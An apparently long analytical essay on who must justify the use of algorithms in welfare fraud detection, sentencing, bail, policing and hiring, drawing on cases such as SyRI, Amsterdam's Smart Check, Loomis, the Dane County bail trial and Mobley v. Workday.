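The Dutch system SyRI linked data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Parliament gave it a specific legal basis in 2014, but Dutch authorities had already been linking files for years. Between 2008 and 2014 they used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects, most of which targeted particular neighbourhoods.

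The Hague District Court (2020) describes how SyRI worked. At least two public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister to run SyRI on their data. The data could include information on work, taxes, property, housing, fines and the obligation to take integration courses. SyRI then produced "risk reports" on people it marked as worth investigating. The authorities kept these reports for up to two years and did not notify the people concerned, who could find out only by asking.

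Civil society groups and two individuals sued, and in February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court weighed SyRI's purpose, fighting fraud to protect the country's economic welfare, against the intrusion into people's lives. It also held that a state that introduces new technology has a "special responsibility" to strike the right balance. In its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court concluded that the legislation failed because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

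Secrecy affects both sides of that balance. If outsiders can't check how a system chooses people, they can't tell how much it helps catch fraud, or whether it singles out people because they are poor or have a migration background. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* reports a substantial risk of such discrimination in the "problem neighbourhoods" where the authorities used SyRI. People also can't correct a risk report about themselves if they don't know it exists.

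A government may have good reason to hide some details from people who would use them to evade detection, but it could still show those details in confidence to a court or an independent inspector. Otherwise, it is asking people to trust it on the question it has to answer.

The court ruled against the SyRI legislation "in its current form", which left open whether the state could lawfully link data to find fraud under a different law. The ruling shows that a legislature's approval doesn't fully justify such a system. Unlike Robodebt, SyRI had legal authority, but it failed because it lacked a justification that others could check.

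### Austria's precise second opinion

Austria's public employment service planned to introduce an algorithm called AMAS nationwide at the start of 2021. It would estimate each jobseeker's prospects and help advisers sort people into categories. Green noted that officials praised it as objective and precise but also described it as only a second opinion.

Both descriptions could be true, but they need different evidence. To defend AMAS as precise, the service would have to compare the system's predictions with what happened to jobseekers and with advisers' own predictions. To defend it as a second opinion, the service would have to show that advisers disagreed with it when they should have, and made better decisions after seeing its predictions.

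The litigation depended on the second description. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, and the service challenged that decision. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the service, but on 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and called for a fresh review. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) discuss the 2023 judgment alongside the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. IOE's *Austria* summarises the judgment as confirming that AMAS made automated decisions, but the lower court later reached the opposite result.

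On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service, according to Eurofound (2025). The court found that AMAS did not breach the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, because advisers kept full authority over decisions and could override the algorithm. The ruling ended a five-year dispute, but the service still can't use AMAS because it had to delete all the data in 2020. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* describes the project as permanently dead.

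The service can fairly complain that a regulator's decision stopped a project that a court later found lawful. But the ruling doesn't show that AMAS would have helped anyone. The court had to decide how much authority advisers kept, and a service could satisfy that test with a tool that predicts badly or sends jobseekers to the wrong courses. The service never introduced AMAS nationwide, so there is also no record of how often advisers across the country would have overridden it.

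### Amsterdam tests a fraud model

Amsterdam tried to avoid all these mistakes. In 2019 it started work on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Caseworkers already made that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. They could involve bank statements, summonses to city hall and unannounced home visits. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real problems. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

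Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city next chose a type of model whose predictions staff could inspect, and excluded nationality, gender and age. It consulted its data protection officer, outside experts, the consulting firm Deloitte and the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables, yet it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

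The results, mainly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, changed at every stage:

| Stage | Whom it wrongly flagged more often | How well it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing process | Women and Dutch nationals | Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people |
| First model, tested on applications from 2021–22 | Non-Dutch applicants (30% more often than Dutch ones), people with non-Western nationalities (nearly twice as often as Western ones), and men | It failed the city's fairness test |
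| Model after correction | Mainly men, with the gap by nationality largely gone | It seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests |
| Pilot in 2023, on nearly 1,600 applications | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals | It flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was hardly more likely to be right |

The city corrected the model by changing how much weight it gave to past cases from people of different nationalities. It measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which for the first model was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Another reasonable measure is the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, and by that measure the first model did worse for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch ones (33.3%). The city chose the first measure because it cared most about who bore the burden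 of needless investigations. That choice is defensible, and the city deserves credit for making it openly.

The model flagged too many people partly because the city had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled as worth investigating. The proportion is far lower among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging people could easily have fixed this, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

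According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. But a person also reviewed each application, according to the joint investigation. If so, the city apparently did not keep those reviews in a form that allowed the comparison.

### Good process or bad idea?

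In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model.

One can see this as a success because the city stated in advance what the model had to achieve, tested it on a limited number of people, and stopped when it failed. The city spent roughly €500,000 of staff time and other resources, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the savings forecast was right, a working model would have recovered that in under three months, ignoring its running costs. Even with a one in four chance of success, the expected savings from a single year (0.25 × €2.4 million = €600,000) would have exceeded the expense, so by this standard it was reasonable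 to try.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, disagrees. He said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea" (Pulitzer Center). He thinks it isn't legitimate to use data on people's past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

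De Zwart's question about the purpose is a good one, and the city couldn't answer it with any of its tests. The city council could have debated it, but members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. She mentioned a colleague's suggestion that the city could have hired more people to make personal contact with residents. An early vote against the project would have saved most of the money. If the council had voted for it, the city would still have needed the pilot to discover that the model didn't work.

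But the case against Smart Check gave weaker support for returning to the existing process. The 3% figure is an argument against any intrusive screening, including by caseworkers, and the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory. Amsterdam had required a far more thorough justification for using the model than for relying on its own staff. It promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and then postponed it several times.

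In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases in its fraud algorithm before using it, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That might work for a system that scores people on parenthood or language, but it would have helped less in Amsterdam, where the bias reversed direction between the test and the pilot. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* in 2026, says that one can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred. If she is right, a delegator can't find out whether its system discriminates without exposing some people to possible discrimination, which is a strong reason to keep pilots small and their consequences reversible.

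The entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, is marked "out of use". It still gives the city's reasons for the project, stating that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process. Someone who read only this entry would think the city had abandoned a model that worked.

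### Using income data to spare people paperwork

Another Amsterdam system that uses income data seems much better justified. Welfare recipients with jobs used to send the city a paper form and a payslip every month so that it could subtract their earnings from their benefit. People made mistakes or sent the form late, and many found it stressful. Since July 2022 the city has been able to get the figures from a national data bureau instead, according to the Algorithm Register's *Support Income Settlement Assistance (OIB)*.

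The city tested the data in a 2021 pilot before relying on them and checked them again between 2022 and 2024. Software now proposes how much to deduct, and an income adviser makes the final decision. If someone starts a first job or their income rises by more than €150 from one month to the next, the city contacts them before deducting anything. The system handles about 75% of incomes, and staff enter the rest by hand.

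Like Robodebt, this system compares welfare records with income data from elsewhere. But it uses monthly figures, which would show that the woman who lost her job halfway through the year had no income in the months when she claimed benefits. A discrepancy leads to a conversation with the claimant instead of a debt. The system is meant to relieve claimants of a task, whereas Robodebt made them find out what they had earned, which used to be the department's job.

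The evidence is incomplete because the city's own description gives no error rates or comparison with the paper forms. An adviser who approves proposals all day may also stop checking them, though a wrong deduction would appear on the claimant's monthly statement, and an adviser can correct it. As with Finland's employment statements, most of the work is applying a settled rule to known facts, so the city doesn't have to defend a prediction about anyone.

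The city set out its case for Smart Check in the register's "Considerations" field, under the headings of equal treatment, effectiveness and proportionality, but left that field blank for the income system.

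## Who decides whether courts and police use algorithms?

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because a named official was in charge of it and thought he couldn't justify it. In American courts, it can be hard to find anyone who decided that an algorithm should influence a sentence.

In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS, which scores offenders' risk of reoffending, as its statewide assessment tool. Its developer, Northpointe, had designed it to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. But the reports that judges read before sentencing also included the scores, and judges were soon using the scores too.

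### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

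Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and he couldn't check how it had scored him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, judging whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or setting the conditions of supervision. The judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have found racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

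All these rules concern how a judge uses the score. The court did not ask anyone to show that sentencing is better with COMPAS than without it, and it said it was in no position to evaluate the research. Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She would have required judges to record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance when they considered it, which would at least have produced reasons that someone could check.

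### Can a score matter without deciding anything?

Green, who doubts that human oversight can make up for a bad tool's flaws, thinks the ruling contradicts itself. If a score may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway, there is no reason to use it. If it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, so the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do that. The trial judge had said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the supreme court relied on this when it upheld the sentence.

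The best defence of the ruling is that proper reasons often support more than one sentence. Suppose a burglar's offence and record would justify either a year in jail or probation with strict conditions. A low score could lead the judge to choose probation, which the other reasons would still independently support. The score would then affect the sentence without the judge breaking the court's rule. The court also worried that judges and corrections officers often decide on intuition or habit, and even an imperfect score might improve on that.

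This defence answers the first half of Green's objection but not the second. A score that decides close cases has to be informative in them, and in Wisconsin nobody had tested whether COMPAS was.

The ruling is also hard for judges to follow. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, yet a judge might not know which she is doing. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* describes an experiment with 340 judges in which the same risk information made them less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. Few of the judges probably intended this.

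### What Virginia's judges did with the recommendation

Virginia made a much more deliberate choice. When Virginia abolished parole in 1994, its legislature expected violent offenders to stay in prison longer. To free up space, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and it chose risk assessment to do this. According to *Assessing Risk*, the state was trying to avert a fiscal "collapse" of its prison system.

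The state's sentencing commission built a checklist that adds up points for age, sex, employment, criminal record and other factors. From July 2002, defendants with low enough scores got a tick on the cover sheet of their sentencing guidelines, next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The commission set the cutoff so that the 25% with the lowest risk would qualify.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. In their working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), they first compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff for the recommendation. Judges did pay attention to the recommendation, since defendants who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

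Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed for defendants the tool covered and for those it didn't. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that the tool increased the chance of incarceration by 1 percentage point overall, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.7. Judges seem to have given low-risk defendants shorter sentences and high-risk defendants longer ones, leaving the total about the same. This probably explains why Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study of Virginia as finding "markedly less jail time". Both findings can be true, because less jail time for low-risk defendants doesn't necessarily mean less for defendants as a whole.

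Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. If the tool recommended 25 in every 100 eligible defendants, judges diverted at most 12 of them, and some of those would have avoided jail without the tool.

Some of the judges' departures from the checklist were understandable. It gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. In the 2019 paper's simulation, full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points. According to the published version's estimate, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, so judges' discretion protected the young but worked against the policy's main aim.

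Judges' use of discretion also differed by defendants' race. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of white defendants with the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence under the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear evidence that adopting the tool changed the statewide racial gap. In the study that Tulane University describes, judges more often declined to offer Black low-risk offenders an alternative to jail.

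Virginia's judges must give written reasons for sentencing outside the guidelines, but Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that the state's sentencing checklist widened the guideline range. A judge therefore complied with the guidelines whether she followed the checklist's recommendation or ignored it. The legislature gave the checklist some influence, and individual judges then decided how much, without having to give reasons that anyone could review.

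A more accurate tool might not have helped much. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model that used far more information, but its AUC was only 0.591, compared with 0.579 for the checklist. An earlier simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm for pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But in that simulation the algorithm made the decisions, whereas in Virginia judges made them, and they had other aims as well.

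### A randomised trial of bail decisions

Dane County, Wisconsin, is one of the few delegators to have run an experiment. In 2016 its board wanted to reduce the "costly jailing of low-risk offenders", according to The Madison Times' *Dane County Board Moves to Reform Criminal Justice System* (2016). The county's justice council was also worried about racial disparities. The county adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or be arrested again before trial.

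From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official who set bail saw the PSA in about half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that staff supplied it when the case number was even. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, so the selection of cases was close to random.

The results are in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Officials moved somewhat towards the tool's recommendations. For defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, their decisions were:

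| Decision | With the PSA | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release without paying | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. The tool did no measurable harm, but it achieved none of the aims that had justified it.

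Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have helped only with that 5%. Following the tool more closely might also have worked against the board's purpose. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the PSA tended to be harsher than officials when the two disagreed.

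The county expanded its use of the PSA four years before these final results came. Clark-Bernhardt's December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would get a PSA from 3 January 2020. Some delay in the results was unavoidable because the researchers needed a two-year follow-up, but the county could have kept the tool to half of hearings until they came. After the Dane County Community Justice Council heard the results, its *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA as a tool used in the county's release decisions.

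Results may be better elsewhere. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so the result cannot be attributed to the PSA alone. The measured effect also depends on how readily judges respond to a score, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows with simulations based on the Dane County trial.

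Researchers are now trying to improve what these tools predict. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone. It evaluates each by the expected results of the decisions, including those that judges didn't make. This is closer to what a court needs to know than whether people with high scores are arrested more often.

### The wrongful arrest in Detroit

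Police departments can usually adopt a tool without approval from a judge or legislature. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image from the shop's camera. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photos, but she had only watched the video and hadn't seen the theft in person, so her choice added little to the software match.

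The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. They had introduced a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. Many residents had opposed it, and the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96% of the time.

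At that rate, if each of 100 searches produced one name, four would be right, and four good leads in serious cases could be valuable. But the other 96 people would become suspects because of their faces. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the crimes are and what officers do before they approach a suspect. Department leaders set the rules on both. Green thinks no such rules would be enough and wants a ban.

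Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to a settlement that bars police from arresting someone based only on facial recognition or going straight from a match to a photo line-up. These rules fix the mistake in his case much better than punishing the detective did, but they leave the decision to use the technology in place.

### What the Bridges judgment required

Meanwhile, British police were using live facial recognition, which scans the faces of everyone who walks past a camera and compares them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, once while he was shopping in Cardiff and once at a protest. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*.

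The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that its data protection impact assessment was inadequate. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the vendor's secrecy about its training data did not excuse this.

This last point matters for any public body that buys a system. The force broke the law because it hadn't properly checked whether the software was biased, though the court didn't find that it was. The force was therefore accountable for its decision to deploy the software, whatever an audit of its outputs might later have shown.

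The court didn't require an act of Parliament, however, and it thought the force's use had been proportionate. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and resumed scanning. A force therefore has to define who it looks for, and where and how it scans, but no elected body has to agree that it should scan crowds at all. The government opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. In January 2026, before it had settled the rules, it announced that it would pay for 40 more camera vans.

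A force can also weaken its safeguards after adopting a tool. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that British police chiefs had raised the confidence threshold for facial recognition searches of a national database, because the lower setting produced more false matches for Black and Asian people. Forces complained that the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the change. The chiefs may have thought the extra leads justified the added risk of false matches, but the people exposed to that risk had no say in the decision.

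### Councils and committees that vote first

More than 20 American cities and counties have tried to give the public a say by passing ordinances that require elected representatives to vote before the police may use a surveillance technology. Green's model is the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Some city councils have banned whole categories of technology. San Francisco banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Oakland banned predictive policing in 2021. Councils seem to reject individual purchases much more rarely, and they more often approve a tool with limits on its use or on how long police may keep the data. Any count of rejections would also miss the tools that departments never proposed because they expected the council to reject them.

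Approval needn't be permanent. In early 2025, Cambridge's council allowed cameras that read number plates, then voted that October to suspend them amid concern about who could get the data. But oversight does little if it can be overruled or avoided. San Diego's privacy board advised against a network of streetlight cameras in 2023, but the council approved it. San Francisco's voters decided in 2024 that police could try some new technologies for a year before seeking approval. In New Orleans, an ordinance restricted facial recognition, yet *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network.

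West Midlands Police in England uses a different kind of forum, an independent ethics committee that has reviewed its data projects and published its advice since 2019. The committee can support a project, ask for minor or major changes, request more information or recommend rejection. It has mostly asked for changes and information. But in 2020 it unanimously refused to support further work on a system for predicting serious violence. The developers had claimed that up to 75% of the system's predictions were right, then found a coding error and cut the figure to below 20%.

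The committee has expertise that most councillors lack, and it sees projects early enough to change them. But it only advises, so the chief constable can overrule it, and it can't review a tool that nobody brings to it. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that a report used to justify banning football fans from a match had mentioned an earlier match that never took place. The false reference came from Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, although he had previously told MPs that AI wasn't involved.

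### Who can refuse an AI-written police report?

Some American police departments now use language models to draft reports from body-camera audio. The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, launched in 2024, and its main selling point is that it saves officers time. A randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues, with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that AI assistance didn't make report writing faster. Newer models may do better, but a department that buys the software to save time should measure whether it does.

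A police report records what an officer saw and why she acted, and courts may rely on it months later. If she reads an AI-generated draft before describing what she remembers, she may adopt the draft's version without noticing.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police departments to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft, which a defence lawyer can then compare with the final version. The officer must also sign to confirm that the report is accurate. As in *Loomis*, the law controls how people use the tool but lets the police decide whether to adopt it. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, went further in 2024. It had no power over what software the police bought, but it told them that it would not accept reports written with AI.

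## Must employers justify using AI to hire, manage and dismiss?

King County's prosecutors could refuse AI-written reports because the police need prosecutors to bring charges. A job applicant has no such power over an employer, and if she refuses to let software score her, she will probably lose her chance of the job. Whether the employer owes anyone a reason for using software to score her therefore depends on the law. Most of the relevant laws cover how a tool treats different groups or what the employer told people about it, and few cover the decision to use it.

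### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that assess candidates for jobs or promotion. N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144* that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice before using such a tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool decides whose applications go to a recruiter:

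| | Applicants | Sent to a recruiter | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 |

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 55% of the men and 40% of the women score above it, the women's ratio is 40 ÷ 55, or about 0.73.

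Since 1978, American federal agencies have used 0.8 as a rough threshold for concern. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. Even a perfect ratio would do little to justify using it, because an employer that picked 30% of each group by lottery would expect a ratio of about 1.00 without distinguishing good candidates from bad ones. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

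New York City's law doesn't require employers to say why they use a hiring tool or whether recruiters would do better. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* lists among the law's main features the right of candidates to ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city interprets this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer that says its recruiters treat the output as one factor among several can conclude that it doesn't have to audit the tool.

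For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers were probably breaking the law, while others didn't use an automated hiring tool or thought theirs was exempt. The title refers to outsiders' inability to tell these cases apart.

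In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better enforcement would produce more audits and notices, but the audits would still measure only differences in results between groups.

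### When an American employer must give reasons

Federal discrimination law comes closer to examining the decision to delegate. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a scoring tool, causes a disparity by race, sex, religion or national origin.
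2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant wins if she shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the employer's needs and the employer refused to adopt it.

The employer that selected 30% of men and 21% of women would have to defend its tool at the second step, usually with evidence that people with high scores do the job better. Suppose it has that evidence, but a short work test would find equally good recruits while selecting 28% of men and 27% of women. An applicant who could prove this would have a strong case at the third step. This is the first step at which the court compares the tool with an alternative and the employer needs a reason for choosing it.

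But the employer needs this reason only if somebody first proves a disparity, as under British equality law. The applicant must also find the alternative herself, although the employer has the data needed to tell whether it works. She may not even know that the employer used a tool.

The federal government has largely stopped helping applicants bring disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints of job discrimination, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote the three-step test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and the order didn't change the statute. But they now have to pay for lawyers and statisticians themselves, or find a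 law firm willing to risk covering the costs.

### Where Mobley v. Workday stands

The most important private case is against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment software and that every employer had turned him down. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates.

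In June 2026 the judge allowed further claims against Workday under California law, and a claim that its software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

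More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

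That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will describe rejection wherever they applied. A proper test would compare how often each kind of employer rejected older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age.

Workday's best argument is that each customer chooses whether to switch on a feature and how to configure it, and that the customer's recruiters then decide whom to reject. If so, the customers, who aren't defendants, made the decision to delegate. If Mobley wins, vendors will have a strong reason to test their products for bias, but no employer will have had to explain why it switched the feature on.

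The age claims would also require a weaker justification than Title VII does. Under the federal law on age discrimination, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can meet this test even if it had a less harmful alternative. The largest group in the best-known case on AI hiring is suing under this law, so the third step of the Title VII test would not apply to their claims.

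### What the states require

State laws fill part of the gap. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Employers there can't blame the software, but applicants still have to prove discrimination.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone much further, requiring employers to complete an impact assessment stating the purpose, intended uses and benefits of a high-risk system, and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, which starts in January 2027, mainly requires employers to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. Employers can meet these requirements without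 recording why they chose to use the system.

California has two relevant sets of rules. Civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. They require employers to keep the tools' data for four years, and they make an employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, relevant in court. The state's privacy regulations address the decision to delegate more directly. A covered business must carry out a risk assessment if it lets software replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring, pay or dismissal. It must identify its specific purpose, without generic phrases such as "to improve our services", and weigh the benefits against the privacy risks.

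The regulator can demand to see that assessment, so the employer has a body to answer to. But the employer weighs the risks itself, and the risks it must weigh are to privacy.

### German works councils

In Germany, an employer may need the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before using AI to manage staff. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the right covers much workplace software.

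If a firm wants software that ranks its call centre staff by how quickly they finish calls, it needs the council's agreement before switching the software on. The council can ask what problem the ranking would solve, propose that managers see only team averages, or insist that nobody lose a bonus because of a score. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. If the firm goes ahead without an agreement, the council can ask a court to stop it.

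This fits Bovens's definition of accountability better than anything in the American rules, because the council can delay or change the project before launch. Since 2021, the council has also been able to bring in an expert at the firm's expense when it has to assess AI, which helps if the firm's managers know only what the vendor has told them about the product.

However, the right concerns monitoring and may not cover other objections to a system. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. Most small firms have no council, and a council represents existing staff. It has rights over guidelines for selecting new staff, including those an AI system draws up, but rejected applicants don't vote in its elections, and it could accept a tool that saves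 its members from reading 10,000 applications.

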